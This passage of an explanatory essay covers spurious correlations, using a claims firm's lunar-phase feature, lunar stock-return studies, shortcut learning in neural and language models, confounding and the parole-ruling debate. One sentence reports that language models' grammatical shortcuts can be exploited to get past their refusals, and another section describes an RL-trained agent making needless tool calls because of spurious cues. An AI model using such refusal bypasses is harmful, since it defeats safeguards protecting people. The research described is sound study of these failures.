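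Results for individual countries are less consistent. *Moon Phases, Mood and Stock Market Returns* (Tan and Floros, 2013) reported significant full-moon effects in six of 59 markets and significant new-moon effects in eight. Of the six full-moon effects, only the one in Jordan was negative. If the moon had no effect, a test at the 5% level would give about three false positives for each phase, and a test at the 10% level would give about six. Markets that move together would also tend to produce false positives together. Eight is more than chance would usually produce at the 5% level, but it is a small number for an effect that is supposed to be worldwide.

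The most direct challenge came from Reschenhofer and Lingler (2013). In *Detecting synchronous cycles in financial time series of unequal length*, they adapted a test for a common cycle in several series at once, which suits the question better than comparing windows of days. They found no significant relationship between stock returns and the phases of the moon, and attributed the earlier findings to unsuitable statistical methods and data snooping.

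Kim and Shamsuddin (2023), in *Stock Market Anomalies*, tested the lunar effect using extreme bounds analysis. This method estimates an effect repeatedly, alongside different combinations of other explanatory variables, to see whether the result depends on which ones the researcher included. They found the evidence for a lunar effect highly fragile.

In *Lunar effect in the times of above-average uncertainty on the financial markets*, Lisicki (2026) examined four indexes of the Warsaw Stock Exchange from 2020 to 2024. Of the 62 new moons and 62 full moons in that period, he kept the 39 of each that fell when the VIX, a measure of expected volatility in the American market, was above 20. The median return on the day of a new moon was above zero for all four indexes, and he concluded that the lunar effect was present.

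The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Only one of the four new-moon results, for the index of small companies, is significant at the 5% level (*p* = 0.018). The other three have *p*-values from 0.061 to 0.097. The four results are also not independent, because the broadest index, the WIG, largely overlaps with the others. When Lisicki widened the window to include the days before and after, the result for the small-company index was stronger (*p* = 0.002), but the other three showed nothing significant. For two of those three, average returns in the wider window were lower around new moons than around full moons.

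A more basic problem is that he compared new-moon returns with zero, not with full-moon returns. Shares can have a positive typical return on any set of days, regardless of the moon. His averages and standard errors allow a rough version of the missing comparison. On the day itself, returns were 0.21 to 0.28 percentage points higher at new moons than at full moons, depending on the index. In every case, the gap is smaller than its standard error, so the data provide no real evidence that returns differ between the two phases.

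His review of earlier research also includes an example of how dividing the data more finely produces more findings. Borowski (2016) studied three Warsaw indexes and found that the phase of the moon made no difference to average daily returns overall. When he tested particular phases in particular months, he found eight significant results, some positive and some negative, such as lower returns at full moons in June for two of the indexes. Three indexes, twelve months and at least three phases give at least 108 combinations. Testing that many at the 5% level would produce five or more significant results on average, even if the moon had no effect.

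### Could investors' moods explain it?

The lunar hypothesis has one advantage over most market patterns, which is that returns cannot cause the moon's phases. It is also hard to think of a third factor that would explain the correlation, apart from holidays that follow a lunar calendar, and Yuan and colleagues checked several of those. If the correlation were firmly established, the most likely explanation would be that the moon affects people.

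The researchers propose mood as the explanation. If people sleep badly or feel low around a full moon, investors may become more pessimistic, and returns may fall. They cite studies that found more visits to family doctors around full moons, meals 8% larger and alcohol intake 26% lower. They also cite a 1978 review that found little effect on psychiatric admissions, suicides or homicides, and they accept that the psychological evidence is inconclusive. Even if the moon has no biological effect, belief in its influence might affect returns. In one survey they cite, 49.4% of respondents believed in lunar phenomena, and investors who expect a bad week at full moon could help to cause one.

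The hypothesis predicted in advance that returns would be lower at full moon, which left less room for choosing a pattern after seeing the data. It also implied that mood should matter more for small companies, whose shares individuals tend to own, than for large ones, which institutions tend to own. When Yuan and colleagues sorted companies on the New York and American stock exchanges into ten groups by size, the estimated effect generally grew as the companies got smaller, but none of the ten estimates was statistically significant on its own. On the NASDAQ exchange, two of the ten estimates were significant at the 5% level, but a weak trend with size appeared only when the researchers left out the smallest companies.

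Later evidence fits the hypothesis less well. If gloom at full moon affects stock returns, there should be a full-moon effect, but Keef and Khaled found none overall, and most of the significant full-moon effects Tan and Floros found had the wrong sign. Someone could defend the hypothesis by saying that new moons cheer people up, but if an effect at either phase counts as support, there are twice as many ways for chance to confirm it.

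The argument also needs more support for its step from prices to returns. Suppose that investors are gloomier at full moon, value shares less, and then recover. Prices would be lowest at full moon. Returns, which measure the change in prices, would be negative in the week before and positive in the week after, so they would roughly cancel out in a window centred on the full moon. The shifted-cycle results show almost no difference for windows centred seven or eight days after full moon, where this version of the theory predicts the largest gains. Returns would be low at the full moon itself if each gloomy day pushed prices down further and each cheerful day pushed them up. That is possible, but it is a different claim from saying that gloomy investors value shares less.

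None of these studies could rule out a small effect of mood, but the evidence for one is weak, and the better-designed tests have tended to weaken it further.

### Lunar effects and the firm's 400 settlements

Some investors would use the moon anyway. The Hull Tactical post rates belief in the effect at four out of ten. It rejects trading on the effect alone but is open to including it in a "kitchen sink" model, which combines many signals and adjusts each one's weight as its usefulness changes. The claims firm's model treats its columns in much the same way, but a fund can drop a failing signal overnight, whereas a signed settlement fixes the payment dates for months. A kitchen-sink model also needs some protection against chance patterns, because each added signal makes it more likely that an unrelated one will look useful.

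Even if the published lunar effect were real, and debtors responded to the moon as strongly as investors supposedly do, the firm could not have detected it. A correlation of 0.03 to 0.07 is below the 0.098 that a single test requires with 400 cases, let alone the 0.22 that chance might produce among 10,000 features. Rearranging the earlier formula gives the number of cases at which a correlation of strength *r* would match the strongest chance result:

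*n* ≈ 2 ln(2*p*) ÷ *r*²

For an *R*² of 0.5%, that is about 4,000 settlements, and for 0.1% it is about 20,000. If the lunar column came top of the list with only 400 settlements, its correlation would be about three times as strong as the largest published estimate. Chance or a payday effect would be a much more likely explanation than the moon.

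## Why trained models rely on features that only happen to predict

The model will use the lunar pattern if doing so lowers its error on the claims firm's records, whether the pattern came from chance or a payday effect. Researchers call a feature a "shortcut" if it predicts well in the training data but fails when conditions change. Training does not filter out shortcuts, and it can even give a shortcut more weight than the real cause.

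### When the firm records the real cause badly

Take the payday effect again, but suppose that the firm has only a rough guess at each debtor's payday. Put closeness to payday on a scale with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and let the firm's recorded value equal the true value plus an independent error with variance *v*. Closeness to the new moon, on the same scale, has a correlation of *r* with the true value. If payment rises by one unit for each unit of true closeness to payday, the least-squares weights are

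recorded payday: (1 − *r*²) ÷ (1 + *v* − *r*²)

new moon: *rv* ÷ (1 + *v* − *r*²)

When *v* = 0.25 and *r* = 0.95, the strongest correlation that 180 days of records could contain, recorded payday gets a weight of 0.28 and the new moon gets 0.68. The moon gets more weight because its correlation with the true payday is 0.95, compared with 0.89 for the firm's recorded guess. Including the moon reduces the average squared error in estimating the payday effect from 0.20 to 0.07.

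About 495 days later, when the correlation has reversed to −0.95, the same weights give an error of 1.94, nearly ten times that of a model without the moon. More settlements from the original six months would not have helped, since least squares approaches these weights as the number of cases grows. With accurate payday data (*v* = 0), the moon's weight would have been zero.

### Features that are easier to learn

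A model may rely on a shortcut even when its data includes good records of the real cause, if the shortcut is easier to learn. Most models learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. When two features both predict the outcome perfectly, this method tends to favour the one that needs the simpler rule. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) describes this "simplicity bias" as one of the standard explanations for shortcuts at the time. Predicting a debtor's payday might require combining the employer, the pay frequency and bank holidays, whereas closeness to the new moon is a single column in the data.

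Text length is similarly easy to use. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) found that systems for detecting fake news and sarcasm relied on it, across datasets in three languages. Held-out data from the same dataset cannot expose such a shortcut, because they contain the same correlation.

### Two skews in the training data

Nagarajan and colleagues wanted to explain why models use shortcuts even when the real cause is neither noisy nor complicated. They studied tasks in which a reliable feature predicts the outcome perfectly through a simple linear rule, while the shortcut is right only most of the time. Models still used the shortcut, and the researchers traced this to what they call geometric and statistical skews.

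A geometric skew concerns borderline cases. Suppose the firm wants to predict whether a debtor will pay in full, and spare income is positive for everyone who does and negative for everyone who doesn't. The moon feature is +1 for due dates near a new moon and −1 for the rest, and its sign matches that of spare income in most cases. Some debtors in this majority are borderline, with spare incomes of 0.5 or −0.5. In the few cases where the signs differ, the spare incomes closest to zero are 2 and −2.

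After long training, many linear models approach a max-margin classifier, which uses the smallest weights that give every case a score of at least 1 in the right direction. With income alone, the weight has to be 2, because 2 × 0.5 = 1. With both features, a weight of 0.8 on income and 0.6 on the moon is enough:

borderline debtor, moon matches: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 1

closest debtor, moon doesn't match: 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 = 1

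The overall size of the weights is now √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1 instead of 2, so the classifier uses the moon even though income alone would have sorted everyone correctly. It will misclassify a new borderline debtor if the moon doesn't match, because the score is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.2.

Real data often show this pattern. Nagarajan and colleagues found that, for handwritten digits and small photographs, the necessary weights grew with the number of training images. They suspect, but do not prove, that larger groups contain more of the rare, difficult cases.

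A statistical skew can arise even without borderline cases. Suppose spare income is always 1 or −1, and the moon matches the outcome in a share *p* of cases. The max-margin classifier would ignore the moon here, but gradient descent takes a very long time to reach that classifier. The first adjustments raise the weight on the moon by 2*p* − 1 times as much as the weight on income, which is 0.8 times as much if *p* is 0.9. Later adjustments are tiny because the model has little error left to reduce.

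For one common measure of error, the exponential loss, the moon's weight settles at ½ ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), or about 1.10. The weight on income keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of the training time *t*. The ratio between them is therefore roughly

moon ÷ income ≈ 1.10 ÷ ln(0.6*t*)

The moon's weight takes about 98,000 units of training time to fall to a tenth of income's, and then about 59,000 times as long to fall to a twentieth. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the decline is similarly slow in a wider class of linear models.

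They also tested this mechanism in neural networks by copying images until the shortcut matched the outcome ten times as often as it didn't. The copies added no new borderline cases, but the networks still relied on the shortcut more than networks trained on a balanced set did. The proofs cover only linear models on deliberately easy tasks, and the researchers expect deep networks on real tasks to fail in other ways too.

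### Patterns in a handful of cases

Networks can learn a shortcut that appears in very few training examples. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a pattern, such as a small square in one corner, to a few training images of a single class. After training, they added the same pattern to test images and counted how often it clearly raised the predicted probability of that class. When the pattern was strong random noise across the whole image, the networks needed only one to three altered images among at least 50,000 to learn it.

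Accuracy fell sharply when every test image carried the pattern but hardly changed on unaltered images, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem. Penalising large weights and adding random noise to the inputs reduced the effect, but limiting the size of each training adjustment did not. The claims firm would face a similar risk if it used a large neural network, which has enough weights to store individual cases. Three unusual settlements could then influence its estimates for every later debtor with similar dates.

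### Shortcuts that nobody planted

Researchers deliberately added most of the shortcuts in these earlier experiments, but more recent work on language models has found many that arose by accident. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models associate the grammatical structure of a sentence with a subject area, and that people could exploit this to get past a model's refusals. The tests did not include models that reason step by step before answering.

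In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced several shortcuts to the data that caused them. Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant through post-training, which combines many datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour. The researchers studied Tülu 3, whose developers at the research institute Ai2 have published all its training data. Only 220 of about 940,000 examples taught the model that Ai2 had made it, but it sometimes claimed that Ai2 had made other companies' models too. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times, 85% of them in a single coding dataset, and the model sometimes answered formally worded questions with code that nobody had asked for.

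The researchers also changed the data to see if the behaviour changed. About 250 examples taught Tülu 3 to reject false claims about inventions, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. The model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, although he did. When the researchers trained new versions with fewer of these examples, or with added examples that accepted true claims, the models rejected fewer true claims. This is much better evidence than a suspicious pattern in the data, because it shows that the examples caused the behaviour.

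Commercial models from late 2025 made similar mistakes. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. Murray and colleagues found inappropriate behaviour in every model they tested. However, they used a tool that searches for failures, so their figures do not show how often users would encounter such behaviour. They also couldn't trace the causes, because the companies do not publish their training data.

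When a question asks whether one statement follows from another, cues such as negation words can give away the answer, even to a model that ignores the first statement. A model that appears to use such shortcuts could instead have memorised the test questions. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested eight language models on new questions that they could not have seen. All eight showed the same shortcut pattern, so memorisation can't be the whole explanation.

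### Agents that search because of a label

A shortcut can also affect the steps a system takes to reach an answer. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in an agent, a language model that can use tools. Its tools were web search and a Python interpreter. They trained it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of which tools the agent used.

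The training set contained 500 factual questions, where web search is useful, and 500 maths questions, where Python is useful. In each training run, the researchers added one cue to every factual question but to none of the maths questions. The cue was a label imitating a web index entry, a tag with the word "reference", or an instruction to put the final answer between tags. None of these cues affects whether a question needs a search.

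They then gave the trained agents maths questions with and without the cue. Some came from DeepMath, which also supplied the maths questions used in training, and others from GSM8K, a separate set of word problems. The table shows how often the agents searched the web.

| Cue in training | Test set | Without cue | With cue | With cue, after added reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tags | DeepMath | 1.7% | 23.4% | 0.0% |
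| Answer tags | GSM8K | 0.0% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| Web index label | DeepMath | 2.7% | 22.6% | 0.0% |
| Web index label | GSM8K | 0.9% | 40.1% | 0.2% |
| Reference tag | DeepMath | 1.8% | 9.5% | 0.2% |
| Reference tag | GSM8K | 1.2% | 21.3% | 0.1% |

In agents trained without the cues, adding one at test time raised the search rate by at most 1.8 percentage points, so the cues themselves did not prompt these searches.

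A developer who checked only the answers could easily have missed the problem. With the web index label, the agent searched on 40.1% of GSM8K questions, but its accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%. Accuracy on the same test fell more with the answer tags, from 93.4% to 81.6%. The extra searches can explain at most 9.5 points of that 11.8-point drop, so the rest must come from some other effect of the tags or from noise.

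When Yang and colleagues tried the reverse, adding programming cues such as the header of a Python notebook to the maths questions, the agents learned almost no shortcut. The cues did not lead them to start using Python on factual questions. The researchers attribute this to competence, because the agent had learned to use search well but had made little progress in maths. They also swapped the cues to check whether their meanings could explain the difference. Programming cues on factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points, and search cues on maths questions had no meaningful effect on the use of Python. They concluded that competence makes a shortcut possible and that a cue whose meaning fits the tool makes it much stronger.

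"Competence" may be slightly misleading here. Training without cues raised the model's accuracy on the factual questions from 25% to 55%, about the same as its accuracy on the DeepMath questions, which had barely changed (58% before training and 56% after). The results therefore fit the idea that a cue becomes linked to whatever behaviour the reward is strengthening at the time. A model that was already good at a task and had stopped improving might not form the link.

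The shortcut also depended on how reliably the cue predicted a factual question. For the answer tags, searches on DeepMath increased by 21.7 points when every training question with the cue was factual, by 11.7 points when 80% were, and not at all when 70% were. This looks like a threshold, but its position is uncertain because the researchers ran each condition only once, for 30 training steps, on a single fairly small model.

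Their remedy was to reward the choice of tool as well as the answer. Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether the question really required each tool call, and every unnecessary call cost the agent half a point:

reward = 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0, − 0.5 × number of unnecessary calls

Two unnecessary searches therefore cancelled the reward for a correct answer. Cue-driven searching almost disappeared, as the last column of the table shows. Accuracy mostly matched or exceeded that of agents trained without a cue. The one clear exception was DeepMath questions with the web index label, where accuracy was 55.2% instead of 59.0%.

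These results all come from maths questions, on which an agent that had stopped searching altogether would do just as well, so they don't show that the agent still searches when it should. The approach also relies on a judge that can recognise an unnecessary step. This is easier when the step is a web search during a maths question than when it is the use of one column among the firm's 10,000.

### When reinforcement learning weakens a shortcut

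Reinforcement learning can also reduce a model's reliance on spurious features. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) added one or two irrelevant numerical facts to each of 500 maths problems. For example, they added *a* = 7 and *b* = −5 to a problem that asked for values of a function. They measured a model's reliance on spurious features as the percentage of its original accuracy that it lost on the altered problems. When they trained a small model with rewards for correct maths answers, this loss fell from 39% to about 17% over 2,000 steps.

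They also tested what determined the model's answers. In one test, they replaced its written reasoning with random reasoning, which should change the answer if the model uses its reasoning. In another, they inserted a wrong suggestion into the question, which should not change the answer. They called the causal structure ideal if only the random reasoning had a statistically significant effect. The number of tasks with this structure rose from one of six to four of six during the same training.

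A second training run, which started from a less developed version of the model, was more erratic. The number of ideal tasks went from zero to one, back to zero and then to two, and reliance on irrelevant facts moved in the opposite direction each time. Across both runs, changes in the two measures had a correlation of −0.68 (*p* = 0.065).

That is weak evidence that the two are closely linked. Judging by the *p*-value, there were about eight data points, which probably include the starting point of each run, where both changes are zero by definition. The rest are successive stages of the same two models, so they are not independent. Both measures could also have improved because the models were getting better at maths. The evidence for the fall from 39% to 17% is more convincing than the evidence for the proposed explanation.

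Distillation trains a model on reasoning written by a stronger one. With the same training problems, it produced higher accuracy than reinforcement learning on the original questions but lower accuracy on the altered ones. In another model, adding reinforcement learning after distillation reduced the gap in accuracy between original and altered questions but did not eliminate it.

Fu and colleagues and the tool-use researchers probably reached different results because the shortcuts they studied affected reward differently. A model that uses an irrelevant number in a calculation usually gets the wrong answer and loses the reward, whereas an agent that makes a pointless search can still answer correctly. The results for Tülu 3 were also mixed, since its accidental habits sometimes grew stronger and sometimes weaker in later stages of training but did not generally disappear. In the claims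 firm's six months of records, relying on the moon makes the estimates more accurate, so the model is not penalised for it.

### Do larger models rely less on shortcuts?

Some evidence favours larger models. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) tested models on prompts containing faulty reasoning. When the reasoning contained a mathematical error, the robustness score rose from about 0.42 for the smallest models to between 0.80 and 0.90 for those with more than 500 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Size made little difference to other faults, such as unnecessary steps, which small models already handled well. Because the study tested errors in prompts, it doesn't show whether larger models are better at avoiding spurious patterns learned in training.

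Murray and colleagues compared model sizes more directly, because the three sizes of Tülu 3 learned from the same example answers. The 8-billion-parameter model followed the accidental patterns most consistently, but the 70-billion and 405-billion models also learned them, and there was no clear trend with size. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) similarly reports that misleading associations in training text cause confident errors that persist as models grow.

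Larger models can also do worse than smaller ones. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examined 375 cases of this in models that handle both images and text. It suggests that larger models may be more easily misled by plausible wrong options, though it did not measure shortcuts directly. When the researchers had both models reason step by step, the larger model's median disadvantage disappeared, but a substantial one remained in 96 of the cases. Some of that improvement probably did not come from the reasoning, because the researchers had selected cases where the larger model did badly, and it would tend to do better on a second attempt anyway.

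Longer reasoning does not reliably stop models from relying on shortcuts. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) constructed tasks on which models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. Tests on new data can also miss shortcuts, because different datasets for the same task can contain the same ones. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) found that, on some datasets intended to test models under new conditions, the models' ranking was unrelated to how much they relied on shortcuts.

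The recent results give little reason to expect size alone to solve the problem. A larger model can represent both the real cause and the shortcut more accurately.

### Removing a shortcut after training

Even a known shortcut can be hard to remove from a trained model. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) studied methods that change the shortcut's value in a new case, run the model on each version and take a weighted average of the predictions. They proved that the right weights depend on the training data. In general, nobody can work them out from just the trained model and new cases with unknown outcomes. Their best method, which chooses among several ways of averaging, performed nearly as well as models retrained on data without the shortcut.

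In the firm's model with payday and the moon, the training data still matter after the moon's effect is averaged out. If the firm averages its estimates equally over all phases of the moon, the moon drops out, but recorded payday keeps its weight of 0.28. A model trained without the moon would have given recorded payday a weight of 0.80. The average squared error is therefore 0.54 instead of 0.20, because training had shifted most of payday's weight to the moon.

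To recover the weight of 0.80, the firm has to average over the moon phases that usually accompanied each recorded payday in the training data. In that data, closeness to the new moon rose by 0.76 for each unit of recorded closeness to payday, so the weight is 0.28 + 0.68 × 0.76 = 0.80. The firm can calculate this because it has the records, but a company that bought only the finished model could not. The firm could also delete the lunar column and refit the model, though the week number or another date column might then carry the same pattern.

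## Why a good predictor can be a bad guide to decisions

The claims firm could use the lunar column to forecast how much its existing settlements will bring in, for as long as the pattern lasts. But the column may be a poor guide to choosing due dates, because the firm's records show only how much debtors paid on the dates they had, not how payment would change if the firm moved those dates.

### Observing a date and setting one

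Statisticians write P(*Y* | *X*) for the probability of an outcome *Y* among cases where *X* happened to take a certain value, and P(*Y* | do(*X*)) for the probability of *Y* if somebody intervenes to set *X* to that value. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (Volodin, Wichers and Nixon, 2020) explains that do() fixes a variable without changing its causes, but lets its effects change. It gives the example of a rooster that crows before every sunrise. The crowing reliably predicts the sunrise, but somebody who moves out of earshot will still see the sun rise.

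For the firm, take the confounder described earlier, a client whose salaried debtors happened to have agreements that began at a new moon. The causal structure has two branches:

client → steady salaries → larger share paid

client → start dates → instalments near a new moon

No arrow runs from the new moon to the share paid. Suppose salaried debtors pay 80% of what they owe and other debtors pay 60%, whatever the date, and the 400 settlements divide like this:

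| | Due near a new moon | Due on other dates |
|---|---|---|
| Salaried debtors | 80 | 60 |
| Other debtors | 20 | 240 |

The average share paid in the records is then

near a new moon: 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.76

on other dates: 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.64

On a debt of £2,000, the new moon seems to be worth £240. But moving a due date doesn't give anybody a salary. If the firm set new-moon dates for all 400 debtors, 35% of them would be salaried, as before, and the average would be

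0.35 × 0.80 + 0.65 × 0.60 = 0.67

Any other date would also produce 0.67, so the true gain is zero.

Writing E for an average and *s* for whether the debtor has a salary, the two quantities are

E(*Y* | *X*) = Σ E(*Y* | *X*, *s*) × P(*s* | *X*)

E(*Y* | do(*X*)) = Σ E(*Y* | *X*, *s*) × P(*s*)

They differ only in the weights. The firm can calculate the second from its records if salary is the only confounder and the firm has recorded it accurately. If the firm has not recorded salaries, it cannot tell from the data that the 0.76 is misleading.

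### The pneumonia patients with asthma

Researchers ran into this problem in the mid-1990s, in a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one of the systems produced rules that people could read, and one rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

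The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that their risk fell below that of the general population. Asthma made the pneumonia more dangerous, but it also led doctors to provide enough extra care to more than offset the danger. A model that learned only the overall result could have recommended sending these patients home, without the care that had lowered their risk.

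Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 25% die without it, and that 95% receive it. Their recorded death rate is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 25% = 6%, well below an average of about 11%. The model estimates P(death | asthma), which is 6%, but the doctor deciding whether to send the patient home needs P(death | asthma, do(outpatient)), which is 25%.

This correlation is not spurious in the strict sense, because asthma really did lead to better survival, through the doctors' response to it. So a system can give bad advice even when every pattern it uses has a causal explanation, if the decision would change one of the causes behind a pattern.

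Testing on held-out data would not have exposed the problem. The researchers set aside 4,352 of the 14,199 patients in one of the project's datasets for testing. Doctors had treated those patients in the same way as the others, so the asthma rule would have predicted their survival too.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, they had a 0.86 chance of ranking a random patient who died as higher-risk than a random survivor, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it. They could have corrected the asthma pattern in the networks too, but had no good way to find other dangerous patterns the networks had learned.

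Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more accurate model that people could still read, and it showed the same asthma pattern. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected, but had not confirmed, that these patients received earlier or more aggressive care. The predicted risk was also lower for patients with no recorded result for a certain blood test, probably because doctors tend not to order it for people who look healthy, so a hospital would not save any lives by no longer ordering it.

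Whether such a model needs repair depends on its use. In *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) considers the original pneumonia model good for health insurers but not for treatment decisions. An insurer that uses it to estimate costs doesn't change patients' care, so the prediction holds as long as hospitals keep treating asthmatics the same way.

The claims firm could make the hospital's mistake with a predictor unrelated to the moon, such as whether a debtor is self-employed. Suppose its staff expect self-employed debtors to miss payments, so they phone each one before every instalment, and these debtors end up paying more regularly than the rest. A model would rate them as reliable. If the firm then stopped phoning them to save money, they would start to miss payments, because the calls had kept them paying.

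### Three roles for the moon

A lunar clause in a settlement could take several forms, and each rests on a different causal claim.

In the running example, the moon sets the date of payment. For the clause to be worth having, this would have to be true throughout the agreement:

E(*Y* | do(due at new moon)) > E(*Y* | do(due on the best ordinary date))

Making instalments due at the new moon could help debtors pay if the moon affected them directly, or if new moons kept falling on days when they had money, perhaps because an employer paid wages by a lunar calendar. If wages were paid by the calendar month, the benefit would last only until paydays and new moons drifted apart. The firm could therefore use its records to predict next month's instalment correctly and still be wrong about the agreement as a whole.

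The moon could instead indicate when some other term works better. The system might propose a lump sum for debtors who settle near a full moon and instalments for everyone else. The firm would be choosing the form of payment rather than the moon's phase, so the moon would not have to affect anybody. But the lump sum would have to do better than instalments near a full moon and worse at other times. Otherwise, the firm could ignore the moon and make the same offer all month. The records would also have to support a fair comparison within each phase. If staff had offered lump sums only to debtors with savings, the comparison would be misleading at any time of the month.

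This claim is harder to establish because it concerns a difference between two differences. Suppose the share paid has a standard deviation of 0.3, and the 400 settlements divide equally between lump sums and instalments and between two phases of the moon. The standard errors are

lump sums against instalments: 0.3 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.03

change in that gap between phases: 0.3 × √(4/100) = 0.06

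The firm would need 1,600 settlements to measure the change between phases as precisely as it can measure the overall gap with 400.

In a third kind of clause, the moon serves as an index that moves the amount, as inflation does in many contracts. Instead of £200 each time, the debtor might owe £220 at a new moon and £180 at a full moon. Here the debtor's ability to pay would have to rise and fall with the phase of the moon, and debtors would have to keep paying about the same share of a larger instalment. Suppose they pay 76% at new moons and 64% at full moons. The average recovered per instalment is

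flat amount: ½ × (200 × 0.76 + 200 × 0.64) = £140.00

lunar amount: ½ × (220 × 0.76 + 180 × 0.64) = £141.20

The gain is only £1.20, even if the pattern is real. If the larger instalment reduced the share paid at new moons from 76% to 74%, and nothing else changed, the average would fall to £139.00 and the clause would lose money. The firm's records can't show how debtors would respond, because no past instalment changed with the moon.

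### Parole rulings and meal breaks

The best-known example of a timing effect in legal data comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which analysed 1,112 rulings, mostly on parole requests, that eight Israeli judges made over 50 days. A judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, with breaks for a morning snack and lunch. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of each session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after the break.

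The decline remained when the researchers adjusted for the seriousness of the crime, time served, previous prison terms and whether a rehabilitation programme was available. They suggested that making repeated decisions tires judges, who then choose the easier option of refusing. Refusals took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for favourable rulings, and the written decisions for refusals were about half as long. But the researchers did not measure fatigue directly, and could not tell whether food or rest made the difference.

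This explanation works only if a prisoner's place in the session was unrelated to the strength of the case. Danziger and colleagues argued that it was unrelated, because cases came up in the order their lawyers arrived, and the lawyers waited in a room where they could not follow the proceedings. The judge decided when to take a break, but did not know the details of the next case.

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, disputed this. They examined the original data, added 227 decisions from 12 hearing days, and interviewed participants, including three lawyers and a parole judge. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, summarises their findings. The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who were less likely to get parole, usually came last in the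 session. Lawyers with several clients chose the order of their cases, and may have started with the strongest.

If this is right, legal representation plays the same part as salaries did in the firm's records, because it affects both the prisoner's place in the session and the ruling. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they allowed for representation, and that few lawyers had several clients. But Chatziathanasiou points out that they did not report whether the decline shrank. They also knew which prison each prisoner came from on only five of the 50 days. The reply is evidence that representation doesn't explain the whole pattern, but representation could still explain much of it.

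Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, found another possible cause. Since favourable rulings take longer, a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will tend to end each session with refusals. He simulated a judge who makes no errors, hears cases in random order and postpones any case that would overrun. Overall, 36% of the cases deserved a favourable ruling, as in the real data. With five minutes left, 12% of those cases would still fit into the session, compared with 46% of the others, so only about one in eight of the cases the judge could still hear would end in a favourable ruling. The postponed case comes first in the next session, which raises the share of favourable rulings there. The simulated decline in favourable rulings was about as steep as the real one.

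The weak point is the assumption that this judge knows roughly how long the next case will take. The thickness of the file might be enough of a clue, but there is no direct evidence that the real judges used it. When Glöckner removed this knowledge, the decline disappeared unless he also copied two other features of the original study: Danziger and colleagues had left the last 5% of cases in each session out of their graph, and each ruling was slightly correlated with the one before. With both features included, the decline was about 15%.

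The simulations show only that scheduling could have produced the pattern. Even so, attributing the whole fall from 65% to nearly zero to fatigue would be a mistake. Glöckner cites a replication by 23 laboratories in which mental depletion had almost no effect. A smaller effect of fatigue remains possible, and other settings allow a cleaner test. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* examines credit officers at a bank, where an electronic system assigned cases effectively at random. The researchers argue that neither objection to the parole study applies to theirs.

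Suppose a company trained a settlement system on records like the parole rulings, with each case's place in the session as a feature. The system could use this feature to value a claim. With the same £10,000 judgment and trial costs as before, the formula from Gans's model gives a settlement of £7,500 for a 65% chance of winning and £1,500 for a 5% chance. The system would therefore advise a claimant near the end of the list to accept £6,000 less than a claimant at the start. That could be a reasonable forecast on average, as long as the court kept arranging its lists in the same way.

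The system could also propose changing the order, for example by offering the other side money to agree to a hearing straight after lunch. This would help if tired judges caused the decline. If the cause was representation, a claimant without a lawyer would probably still lose even if heard first. Hiring a lawyer might be better advice, but only if lawyers improve their clients' chances and don't simply take on stronger cases. If the cause was scheduling, an earlier slot would not help a weak claim. The system could not work out which of these was true from the rulings alone.

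Supporters of AI in the courts often cite the parole study and point out that machines do not get hungry. Chatziathanasiou argues that the evidence is too weak to support this argument. A model trained on the rulings would also learn the pattern, whatever had caused it. If tiredness did affect the judges' decisions, the software could reproduce that effect at any time of day.

### Learning by intervening

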